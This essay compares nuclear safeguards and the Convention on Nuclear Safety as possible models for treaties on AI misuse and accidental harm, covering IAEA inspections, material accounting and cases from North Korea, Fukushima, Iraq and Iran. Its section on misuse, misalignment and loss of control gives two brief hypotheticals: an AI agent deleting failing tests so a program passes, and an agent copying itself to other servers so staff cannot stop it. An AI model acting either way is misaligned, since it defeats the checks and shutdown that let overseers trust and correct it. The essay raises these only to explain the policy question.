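# Nuclear safety conventions and nonproliferation safeguards as a model for AI accident risk

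## Two kinds of nuclear danger and the question they raise for AI

International nuclear law is the body of treaties, standards and codes of conduct that governs how states handle nuclear material and run nuclear reactors. States built most of it in reaction to particular events, as Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), writes in the opening chapter of the IAEA's *Nuclear Law* (2022), and different dangers ended up under different agreements. One set, centred on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), aims to keep civilian nuclear material out of bombs. A second set, which states began to draw up after the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986, deals with accidents at peaceful plants. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two comparable worries, that people will use AI systems to do harm and that AI systems will do harm nobody wanted. It is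 an open question whether unwanted harm from AI needs its own treaty, like those for nuclear accidents.

### Hidden plutonium and a meltdown

North Korea joined the NPT on 12 December 1985. The following year it started up a small reactor at Nyongbyong, and around 1987 it began to build a plant nearby that it called the Radiochemical Laboratory. Some of the uranium fuel in a reactor turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. A reprocessing plant like this one can separate the plutonium from the used fuel, and the plutonium can then be used in a bomb.

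The NPT obliged North Korea to let the IAEA check its nuclear material, and inspections began in 1992. North Korea told the inspectors that it had reprocessed fuel only once, in 1990, and showed them the plutonium and liquid waste from that campaign. The inspectors took samples, and inconsistencies began to appear in July 1992, according to *INFCIRC/419*, the IAEA's record of the case. The samples suggested that North Korea had plutonium it had not declared. The rest of this account comes from the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002). The agency asked to see two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. It also refused a formal special inspection, and on 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors found the country in non-compliance and referred the matter to the UN Security Council. In May 1994 North Korea hurriedly unloaded the reactor's fuel in a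 way that left inspectors unable to reconstruct what had been in the core, and the agency never got a complete picture of the country's nuclear activities.

The inspectors suspected diversion, which means moving nuclear material from declared peaceful use to weapons or to unknown purposes. Reactor safety plays no part in the IAEA's account, and there is no reason it should, because a reactor that never leaks or overheats makes plutonium just as well as an unsafe one.

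Japan is the opposite case. It has no nuclear weapons, and in July 2010 its science ministry, MEXT, reported the IAEA's conclusion for 2009 that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". Eight months later, on 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake damaged the power lines that supplied Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear power plant on the east coast. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, as designed, but nuclear fuel stays hot after shutdown, and the pumps that cool it need electricity. The tsunami that followed ran up to about 14 metres, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2011*, and the plant's sea wall was 5.7 metres high. Only one of the site's emergency diesel generators still worked after the flooding.

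Fuel melted in all three reactors, their containment vessels failed, and hydrogen explosions damaged three reactor buildings. More than 100,000 people had to leave their homes, and many still could not return four years later, according to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, said a major cause was the widespread belief in Japan that its plants were so safe that an accident of this size was unthinkable. The operators accepted this belief, and neither the regulators nor the government questioned it. The plant's designers and emergency planners had assumed that no plant would lose all electrical power for more than a short time, and had not considered that several reactors on one site might fail together.

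None of this affected Japan's standing under the NPT. At the end of 2011 Japan was one of 51 states under what the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in 2011* calls integrated safeguards, which the agency offers only to states where it has concluded that all nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IAEA lists daily satellite images of the damaged plant and an analysis of the radioactive substances it held among its safeguards work for the year, although the NPT did not require this help.

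The treaty's wording explains why. In nuclear law, safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to verify that states do not use declared peaceful material and facilities for weapons. Article III of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), requires states without nuclear weapons to accept these checks for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they keep their promises under the treaty. None of the treaty's eleven articles sets a standard for reactor design, staff training or sea defences, or requires a state to warn its neighbours of a radioactive release. Under Article III, safeguards must also avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to help one another obtain it, so if anything the treaty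 favours building more reactors.

A state could therefore run a fleet of dangerous reactors and still comply fully with the NPT. Safeguards inspectors count fuel rods to check whether any are missing, while others are responsible for safety features such as the height of the sea wall.

### One agency with two mandates

The IAEA has worked on both kinds of danger since it began. It grew out of a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in which US President Dwight Eisenhower outlined an international body for the peaceful use of atomic energy. States adopted its founding treaty, the IAEA Statute, on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957.

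Article III of the Statute lists the two tasks in consecutive paragraphs. Paragraph A.5 authorises the IAEA to run safeguards so that the material, equipment and information it makes available are not used to "further any military purpose". Paragraph A.6 authorises it to set safety standards that protect health and reduce danger to life and property, and to provide for their application. Both paragraphs cover only projects that the agency assists or supervises, deals between states when the parties ask, and a single state's activities when that state asks.

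So in 1957 the agency had no general right to enter a country's reactors, either to count the fuel or to inspect the cooling pumps. Later treaties changed this more for safeguards than for safety. Under the NPT, every party without nuclear weapons must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. But most countries apply the agency's safety standards voluntarily, as Grossi notes in the IAEA's book, and the main treaty on plant safety leaves responsibility with the state where the plant is located.

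The vocabulary is a trap for newcomers, since in ordinary English a sea wall is a safeguard. In nuclear law it belongs to nuclear safety, which means preventing accidents at nuclear facilities and limiting the harm if they occur. Nuclear security is different again: it means preventing theft, sabotage and other malicious acts against nuclear material and facilities. Case Lackner, Kirsten and Höfter, in *Harnessing Peaceful Uses*, a brief from a Vienna research centre on non-proliferation, draw the line between safety and security by cause. Human error and natural catastrophe are matters for safety, and people with malicious aims are a matter for security. Safeguards also have to reckon with intent, but there the possible culprit is the government that owns or licenses the plant. (Grossi counts civil liability, the rules on who pays for nuclear damage, as a fourth pillar of nuclear law.)

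### The treaties and the parties they bind

The comparison with AI relies mainly on four treaties. The dates below come from the IAEA's book, and the descriptions of the three later treaties draw on short summaries in the agency's *Nuclear safety conventions*.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | Bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and has those states accept safeguards |
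| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident | 26 September 1986 | 27 October 1986 | Obliges a state to tell others about an accident that could affect them across a border |
| Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency | 26 September 1986 | 26 February 1987 | Sets out how states and the IAEA help a country in a nuclear emergency |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | 20 September 1994 | 24 October 1996 | Commits states with civil nuclear power plants on land to basic principles of safety |

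The NPT and the safeguards agreements used to verify compliance with it make up the safeguards regime. The other three treaties belong to the safety regime, as does a convention adopted in 1997 on the safe management of spent fuel and radioactive waste.

A treaty is a written agreement that binds only the states that consent to it. Consent often takes two steps: a government signs, and later it ratifies, by completing the approval its own law requires and depositing a document that confirms this. Each treaty sets the number of consenting states it needs to take effect. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, in the Centre for International Law's text, needed only three and took effect 31 days after its adoption. The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) needed 22, including 17 with a nuclear plant whose reactor had already sustained a chain reaction, and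 this took two years. The NPT could not take effect until Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and forty other states had ratified it.

A party can also leave the NPT, but it must give three months' notice and state which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea announced its withdrawal in March 1993, during the dispute over inspections, and suspended the withdrawal in June.

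A state bound by a convention is called a contracting party, and regional organisations of states can be contracting parties too. *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, a page from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, lists 136 parties to that convention. They include Euratom, the European atomic energy community, and three UN agencies, one of which is the World Health Organization.

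Companies do not appear on such lists. The Tokyo Electric Power Company ran Fukushima Daiichi, but Japan owed the duties under the conventions. A safety treaty therefore governs operators only indirectly, through a national regulator. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, this regulator has legal authority to grant licences and to regulate a plant from the choice of site to decommissioning. National law must prohibit operating a plant without a licence, and must provide for inspections and for suspending or revoking licences. The state must also keep its regulator effectively separate from any organisation that promotes nuclear energy because, as Case Lackner and colleagues argue, oversight has to be free of undue influence from those who promote or use the technology. Before 2011, Japan had spread these responsibilities over several bodies, and by Amano's account in the IAEA's summary,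 it was not always clear which of them had authority.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

The closest AI equivalent of a reactor operator is a frontier AI developer, an organisation such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. These developers train a model once and then let many people use it, so both the developer and the users may contribute to whatever goes wrong.

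Misuse is harm that a person or state deliberately causes with an AI system. Suppose criminals use a model to write software that locks a hospital's computers, then demand a ransom. The model has done what they wanted, and the fault lies in their intent.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or follows patterns of behaviour, that its developers and users did not intend. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer by itself, to make a faulty program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that the program fails. The company wanted a working program, and the agent's developer did not intend to build a system that cheats.

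Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, an agent that manages a firm's servers might copy itself to machines elsewhere. If staff then switched off the original, the copies would keep running and nobody could find them all.

These categories overlap. A saboteur might deliberately release a system that nobody can stop, which would be both misuse and loss of control. But misalignment does not always lead to loss of control, because someone may notice a misaligned system within the hour and fix it.

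### The question for AI

Two possible treaties correspond to these harms. A misuse ban would prohibit building or using AI for specified harmful purposes, such as making biological weapons. An AI safety convention would cover how to prevent and report unintended harm from AI systems, whatever their purpose. The ban's closest nuclear counterpart is the NPT, and the convention's are the treaties on plant safety, accident notification and emergency assistance.

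Suppose that states agreed on the ban and, optimistically, that every party complied and could prove it to the others. Would they still need a separate agreement on AI systems that cause unintended harm?

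## How safeguards check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons

Countries without nuclear weapons prove that they comply with the NPT mostly by accounting for their nuclear material. Each country tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them, and inspectors check the figures against the material itself. Every nuclear bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so if all the material a country has declared is still there, and it has hidden none, it has no other material to make a bomb from. Inspectors can check declared material fairly well, but finding hidden material is much harder, and until the early 1990s the IAEA put little effort into it.

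### What states promise

In Article II of the NPT, as published by UNODA, each party without nuclear weapons promises not to accept them from anyone, not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to seek or receive help in making them. Article III requires these states to accept the IAEA's checks. It also bars all parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment designed to process it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply to the material. Under Article IV, only states that keep their promise not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons have the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

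These promises are hard to police because civil and military programmes share much of their technology. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction in most reactors. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few per cent for ordinary reactor fuel, or to about 90% for weapons. The NPT does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing plants, so a country may lawfully own machines that could make bomb material, and the IAEA has to verify how it uses them.

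### From a declaration to the Security Council

Each state concludes its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, based on the agency's template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. This is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement because it covers all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, last revised in 2022, explains how these agreements work.

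The state first declares its nuclear material and facilities. For each facility, it sends the agency design information, such as the layout, the amount and form of the nuclear material, and its route through the plant. For a new facility, the first details are due as soon as the government decides to build. Safeguards do not cover uranium still in the mine, and they apply in full only once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

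For accounting, each plant consists of one or more material balance areas, zones where the operator can measure all nuclear material that enters and leaves. The operator keeps a ledger of receipts, shipments and losses for each area, and the state reports the changes to the IAEA. The operator also periodically counts or measures all the material present, which is called a physical inventory taking.

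Seals and cameras save inspectors from repeatedly measuring the same material. An inspector who has measured a drum of plutonium oxide can seal it, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, the old measurement still holds. A camera over a storage pool does a similar job. The IAEA calls these methods containment and surveillance, though "containment" here does not refer to reactor containment vessels. While the seals and cameras work, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge.

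During inspections, the agency's staff compare the ledger with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and take samples. Radiation detectors let them identify material without opening its container. They also have to anticipate how an operator might hide a diversion. Concealment methods in the glossary include replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, overstating how much material went to waste, and borrowing material from another plant during the inspection.

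IAEA staff then evaluate the results. They compare the shipments one plant reports with the receipts another reports, look for patterns in the accounts, and draw a conclusion for each state. The agency publishes these conclusions in a yearly report.

If inspectors find a problem, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors, where diplomats from 35 states decide whether the state is in non-compliance, meaning in violation of its safeguards agreement. Article XII of the IAEA Statute directs the Board to report a violation to the UN Security Council and General Assembly and to call on the state to correct it. The agency can do little more than withdraw its help and suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

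### How much material, and how quickly

The IAEA cannot investigate every missing gram of nuclear material, so it plans its inspections around a threshold called the significant quantity. This is the approximate amount of material with which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". It allows for losses during manufacture, so it differs from the critical mass, the minimum needed for a chain reaction.

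Inspectors also have to work quickly. For each form of material, the agency estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency assumes that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested all the other components.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
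|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in pure compounds or unused mixed fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), as metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium in unused compounds | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 weeks |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

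A timeliness goal is the longest the agency wants to take to detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity. Under an older IAEA rule, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this time was to roughly match the conversion time, but it could be longer in states where the agency had found no sign of hidden activities.

IAEA guidelines call for a check of highly enriched uranium every month, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). But a state with everything else ready could turn such uranium into bomb parts in one to three weeks, so it could finish between two visits. Monthly checks give useful warning only if the state still has other work to do, or if it fears what will happen after the next inspection.

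### Why a large plant cannot balance its books exactly

At the end of each accounting period, inspectors compare what should be in a material balance area with what is there. The difference is called material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

When the material is in countable items, such as the sealed fuel assemblies at a power reactor, material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, and any other result calls for an investigation. A plant that handles powders or liquids never gets exactly zero, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks to the equipment.

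A large reprocessing plant might receive 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year in used fuel (an assumed figure). If it starts the year with 300 kilograms in stock, sends out 7,950 and ends with 340, its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 300 + 8,000 − 7,950 − 340 = 10 kilograms.

The missing 10 kilograms could easily be measurement error, even though it is more than a significant quantity. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its balance, which for 8,000 kilograms is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

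The 1% is a standard deviation, so one can calculate how likely inspectors are to notice a theft. Suppose they raise an alarm only when MUF exceeds a threshold that it would exceed by chance in one year out of twenty if nothing had been stolen. If the errors follow a bell curve, that threshold is about 132 kilograms. An operator who steals 8 kilograms raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 6%. For the probability to reach 95%, the operator would have to steal about 263 kilograms, or nearly 33 significant quantities.

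The IAEA's uncertainty figures date from the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But it would need a far lower uncertainty, about 2.4 kilograms or 0.03% of the year's plutonium, to detect the loss of 8 kilograms with the same reliability.

One remedy is to balance the plant's material accounts more often. In a month only about 667 kilograms would pass through this plant, so a 1% measurement error would be less than 7 kilograms. This helps against a sudden theft, but less against an operator who takes a little every month, because the monthly errors add up. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of about 23 kilograms for the year. But a badly calibrated tank gives readings that are wrong in the same direction every month, and if all the errors were of this kind, the total would be 80 kilograms again. Plutonium stuck in pipes and filters adds to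 the uncertainty, since operators mostly have to estimate it from models.

The IAEA therefore uses other checks alongside the material balance. Inspectors compare the building with its declared design, which makes it harder to hide an extra pipe. They test the operator's instruments against known standards and send samples to the agency's own laboratories. Cameras, seals and unattended radiation monitors cover the places where material could leave. To divert the 8 kilograms, an operator would have to evade all these checks and also hide the loss in the accounts.

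This kind of protection is much harder to quantify than a material balance, because it is difficult to estimate how likely a camera is to catch a clever theft. The IAEA says it aims to provide "credible assurances", not certainty, and it relies on the risk of early detection to deter governments.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

This accounting starts from what a state has declared. Iraq was an NPT party with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the IAEA regularly inspected its declared material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors mandated by the Security Council discovered that Iraq had secretly worked on uranium enrichment and weapon design. Some of this work took place at the Tuwaitha research centre, in buildings that safeguards inspectors had not entered when they visited the site.

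Iraq's safeguards agreement covered everything Iraq had a duty to declare, whether or not it had done so, but in practice the IAEA had concentrated on declared sites and had few ways to look beyond them. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) treat pre-1991 safeguards as part of a separate stage in the system's history. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a set of reforms to help it check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency could make some of the changes under its existing powers. For the rest it needed new consent from states, and in 1997 its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol as a template for that consent.

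A state with an additional protocol in force reports to the IAEA not only on its nuclear material but also on its uranium mines, research related to the fuel cycle, the buildings at its nuclear sites, and exports of specialised goods such as heavy water and very pure graphite. Inspectors also gain what the protocol calls complementary access, normally at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the site. They can wipe dust from surfaces and analyse it for traces of enriched uranium or plutonium, which may reveal undeclared activity long after the equipment has gone.

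The agency's analysts use this information to list the plausible routes by which a particular country might get material for a bomb, without judging whether its government intends to take any of them. In one example from the glossary, a state diverts used fuel it has declared, reprocesses it secretly at a declared plant, and turns the plutonium into metal at a hidden site. The agency then plans its checks to give itself a chance of noticing each step.

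The agency can conclude that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities only if the state has both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. A state can decline the protocol and still belong to the NPT. The agency first drew this conclusion in 1999, and it had done so for Japan before the Fukushima accident. The conclusion means that the agency looked widely and found no indication of diversion or hidden work, but it does not prove that none exists.

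### What safeguards leave out

The NPT recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because each exploded a nuclear device before 1967, the treaty's cut-off date. Article III does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has instead made a voluntary offer, giving the IAEA a list of facilities from which the agency chooses some to inspect.

These states can also withdraw material from safeguards. For 2024, the agency concluded that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful use or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. If a state without nuclear weapons removed material for an unknown purpose, that would count as diversion. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, accept safeguards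 only on particular items.

Even under a comprehensive agreement, a state without nuclear weapons may take material out of safeguards for some military uses, such as powering a submarine, because the NPT bans nuclear explosives but not all military uses of nuclear energy. The state has to inform the IAEA and agree on the arrangements with it.

Safeguards do not cover plant safety, as Japan's case showed. Even the design information that a state sends to the IAEA covers only the features that matter for tracking material. Accidents appear in the accounts as losses or waste. If material is lost beyond recovery in an accident, the operator enters it under the code LA, for "other loss", which also covers theft. Accident waste that might still be recovered goes under TW, for "retained waste". The operator must also record how it established the cause and size of an accidental loss, but safeguards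 inspectors use this record only to explain the gap in the accounts.

Similarly, if a ban on AI misuse closely copied nuclear safeguards, inspectors might confirm that nobody had used a system for a forbidden purpose but have no reason to check whether the system was safe.

### Lost track of uranium in Iran

The IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed facilities since.

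Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%. If all of it was at 60%, it contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has also said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but added that this does not mean Iran has a bomb. The IAEA should check such material every month but has not seen it since June 2025, so it has no closing stock for the accounting formula. In June 2026, Grossi told the Board that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at these sites (IAEA, 2026).

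Just before the strikes, Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors had to cancel a visit there planned for the day the bombing began. The Associated Press reports that by November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. In the latest quarter, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr.

On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in twenty years. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the reported vote as 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. The immediate ground was Iran's failure to cooperate with an older investigation into uranium traces that inspectors had found at undeclared sites, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The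 vote came fifteen months after the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) describes the report to the Security Council as a step the IAEA Statute requires.

Iran's foreign ministry denies any non-compliance and says that what others call non-compliance results from the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks cannot explain the finding of 12 June 2025, which came before them. They more plausibly explain why Iran has shut inspectors out since. Iran told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening its nuclear facilities, and it asked for assurances that information about its programme would stay confidential. A government that expects to be bombed has a reason not to reveal where its uranium is, whether or not it wants a weapon. The IAEA responds that Iran cannot suspend its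 safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors away.

Safeguards partly worked here. The amount of unverified uranium is known because inspectors had measured it earlier. But the agency has no force of its own to compel access, and its Board has demanded access for more than a year without getting it.

### A third failed review conference

The dispute also affected the NPT's review conferences, where the treaty's 191 parties meet every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one, the third in a row to do so, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

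The president of the 2026 NPT Review Conference, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, never put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. A main obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Flatoff and Kimball (2026) report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on keeping the reference to Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Earlier conferences had failed over other disputes. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

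Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Eleven days later, he told the Arms Control Association's annual meeting (2026) that the result was disappointing but not surprising, and that some common ground remained. Little has changed legally, because the treaty stays in force without a final document and inspectors get their rights from the safeguards agreements, which a failed conference does not affect. The damage is more likely to be political. States without nuclear weapons accept inspections as part of a bargain in which the weapon states commit to pursuing disarmament. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the weapon states after the conference that they were wrong to expect one side of that bargain to hold without the other.

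## How the Convention on Nuclear Safety works

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country writes a report on its own nuclear power plants every three years and answers other countries' questions about it. Reactor safety has no equivalent of the safeguards system, in which inspectors have a legal right to enter declared nuclear plants and a government that keeps them out can be referred to the Security Council. The states that negotiated the convention knew that system well and decided not to copy it.

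### Why states chose principles over inspection

After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, governments took five months to agree on two treaties about notification and assistance, and eight years to agree on one about plant safety. The first two were quick partly because they did not cover reactor design. Stephen Burns, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains in a chapter of Nick and Burns' *Principles and Practice of International Nuclear Law* (2022) that a debate on safety standards could easily have become one about the faults of Soviet reactors.

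Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, outlined the limits of a safety treaty less than a month after the Chernobyl accident. He told the agency's Board that responsibility had to stay with national governments, because "they alone can legislate" and only they could enforce the rules. He thought governments might have to meet minimum standards, and he wanted more international review of plants. But he said he was not suggesting safety inspections "in any way parallel to the safeguards".

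Formal work began only after the member states of the European Community proposed a conference on nuclear safety in 1990. The conference met in September 1991 and took a position similar to Blix's. According to the IAEA, it declared that safety "should be primarily enforced at national levels". A group of experts then met seven times between May 1992 and February 1994, and a diplomatic conference adopted their text, with changes, on 17 June 1994.

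The experts took the treaty's duties from basic safety principles that the IAEA published in 1993 and left the agency's detailed technical standards as advice. National regulatory systems differed widely, so any precise rule would have suited some countries badly. Technical guidance also changes. If a treaty fixed how many hours a plant's backup batteries must last, every improvement would need a new round of ratification. Critics compared the result unfavourably with aviation and shipping, which do have international standards.

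The preamble calls the treaty an "incentive Convention", meaning that it relies on reporting and peer pressure instead of inspection and sanctions. The phrase is a little misleading, since the convention offers no money or other reward for good behaviour. Odette Jankowitsch, secretary to the group of experts, explained "incentive" as encouragement or emulation. A government would see what others were doing and want to keep up.

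The negotiators assigned the reviews to government officials from the other parties, although the IAEA's own nuclear safety advisory group had recommended internationally recognised experts who were independent of the organisations that manage national safety programmes. The lawyer Menno Kamminga criticised this choice in 1995, and Čavoški (2013) took up his criticism after Fukushima in *Revisiting the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

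### What the treaty requires

The convention covers land-based civil nuclear power plants and the fuel stores and waste facilities on the same site that directly serve them. It excludes military reactors, ship reactors, research reactors and stand-alone reprocessing plants. The convention stops covering a power plant once the operator has permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely, and the regulator has agreed to a plan for dismantling the plant. In 2026, Lithuania presented itself for the first time as a country with no operating nuclear installation, according to a notice from its nuclear regulator, VATESI, *Lithuania's success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

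New reactor types may not fit this definition neatly. ASNR, the French regulator, reports in *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) that France, Japan and Canada proposed discussing which reactors the definition should cover. So far the parties have agreed only to consider how to discuss it.

Most of the duties begin by requiring that each party "shall take the appropriate steps to ensure" something. The wording below comes from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text*.

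Articles 7, 8 and 9 set out who is responsible for safety. Articles 7 and 8 contain the rules already described on licensing, inspection and the regulator's separation from bodies that promote nuclear energy. Article 8 also requires the state to give its regulator enough authority, expertise, money and staff. Article 9 places prime responsibility for safety on the licence holder, usually the company that runs the plant, and requires the state to ensure that the company meets it. A regulator's approval therefore does not relieve the company of its duty, and a state cannot excuse itself because the plant was private.

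Article 14 requires a thorough safety assessment before a plant is built and another before it starts up. The assessment must then be kept current throughout the plant's life as operating experience and new safety information come in. Tests and inspections must also confirm that the plant still matches its design. Article 17 applies a similar rule to the site, which for a coastal plant means reassessing the flood risk when there is reason to.

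Article 18 requires "several reliable levels and methods of protection" against a release of radioactive material. Engineers call this defence in depth. If a pump fails, a second pump should take over, and if the fuel melts anyway, the containment building should keep most of the radioactivity inside. The article also requires a plant's technology to be "proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis", so a new design is allowed if it has been properly tested or analysed.

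The convention's most demanding duty, on paper, concerns old plants. When a state joins, Article 6 requires it to review its existing reactors as soon as possible and urgently make all "reasonably practicable" improvements. If a plant still cannot reach the necessary level of safety, the state should plan to shut it down as soon as practically possible. The shutdown clause uses "should" rather than "shall", and it lets the government take into account its energy needs, the alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic effects of closure, which gives a government that wants to keep an old reactor running many grounds for doing so.

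None of these duties specifies a technical figure. Even the article on radiation exposure refers to dose limits that each country sets. Čavoški calls the Convention's use of "appropriate" a "rather unfortunate choice of word", though she accepts that it lets the duties keep pace with changing standards. The word also makes a breach hard to prove.

### The review that ended in April 2026

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's main international check is the review meeting. The latest review cycle began in September 2024, when the parties split into seven country groups, each including states with large nuclear programmes, small programmes and no programme. The figures that follow come from the Convention's *Summary Report* (2026) unless another source is named.

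By April 2026 the convention had 98 parties (97 states and Euratom). Only 37 of them had a nuclear power plant that was running, under construction or permanently shut down. The others also have an interest in nuclear safety, because an accident in a nearby country can contaminate their land. Article 16 requires countries facing this risk to prepare and test emergency plans.

National reports were due on 1 September 2025. The IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) advises that the national regulator should write the report with the plant operators' help, and that the report should cover the whole national safety programme, not just changes since the previous report. Every party can read every report and submit written questions about it. In this cycle the parties asked 5,481 questions by mid-December and had until 16 March 2026 to answer.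 They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered.

The parties' effort was very uneven. France sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries and received over 240 questions, while 33 parties asked no questions.

Delegations from 87 parties then met in Vienna from 13 to 24 April. In the first week, each country group went through its members' reports. The country under review gave a presentation and answered the written questions, and the group held a discussion. The officers who run a group all come from countries outside it. One of them, the rapporteur, drafts a review of each country beforehand, and the group settles the final wording by consensus. Because the group includes the country under review, that country has some say over the wording of its own review.

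The review groups have little time for each country. Eight of the 87 delegations gave no presentation, so seven groups had five days to review 79 countries, or a little over two a day for each group. France's entire nuclear programme, which drew 240 questions, was reviewed in part of one Friday.

The groups give two grades of praise and two kinds of criticism. In 2026 they recorded 22 "good practices", 207 "areas of good performance", 164 "challenges" and 57 "suggestions". France received one good practice, for an industry plan to anticipate its need for skilled workers, and nine areas of good performance. *CNS Review Meeting 2026* (2026), a notice from the Swiss regulator ENSI, reports that Switzerland received four areas of good performance and one challenge, the long-term availability of expertise at home. These results are hard to compare across countries because, as the parties noticed,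 different groups judged in different ways, even though the parties had introduced checklists to prevent this.

In the second week the parties agreed on a public summary. Much of the argument over the draft was about the war in Ukraine, including Russia's presence at the Zaporizhzhia plant, which the *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) condemned.

The public sees little of the process. Article 27 keeps the debates confidential, and only twelve countries had put their reports on the IAEA's website by the time of the meeting. The IAEA publishes the others 90 days afterwards unless a country objects. The agency argues that confidentiality lets officials speak more frankly, which is plausible, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how frank they were.

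### What happens to a party that does not report

Thirteen parties sent no report for the 2026 meeting, although Article 5 requires every party to send one. The official summary names them: Angola, Benin, Bolivia, Cambodia, Congo, Lebanon, Liberia, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Moldova, Myanmar and Tunisia. It also says all parties are "highly encouraged" to take part in the whole cycle, and it asks the IAEA to continue its training activities. The thirteen face no other consequences, as the treaty provides for no fine, suspension or referral to a higher body. If two parties disagree about what the convention requires, Article 29 requires them to consult each other at a meeting.

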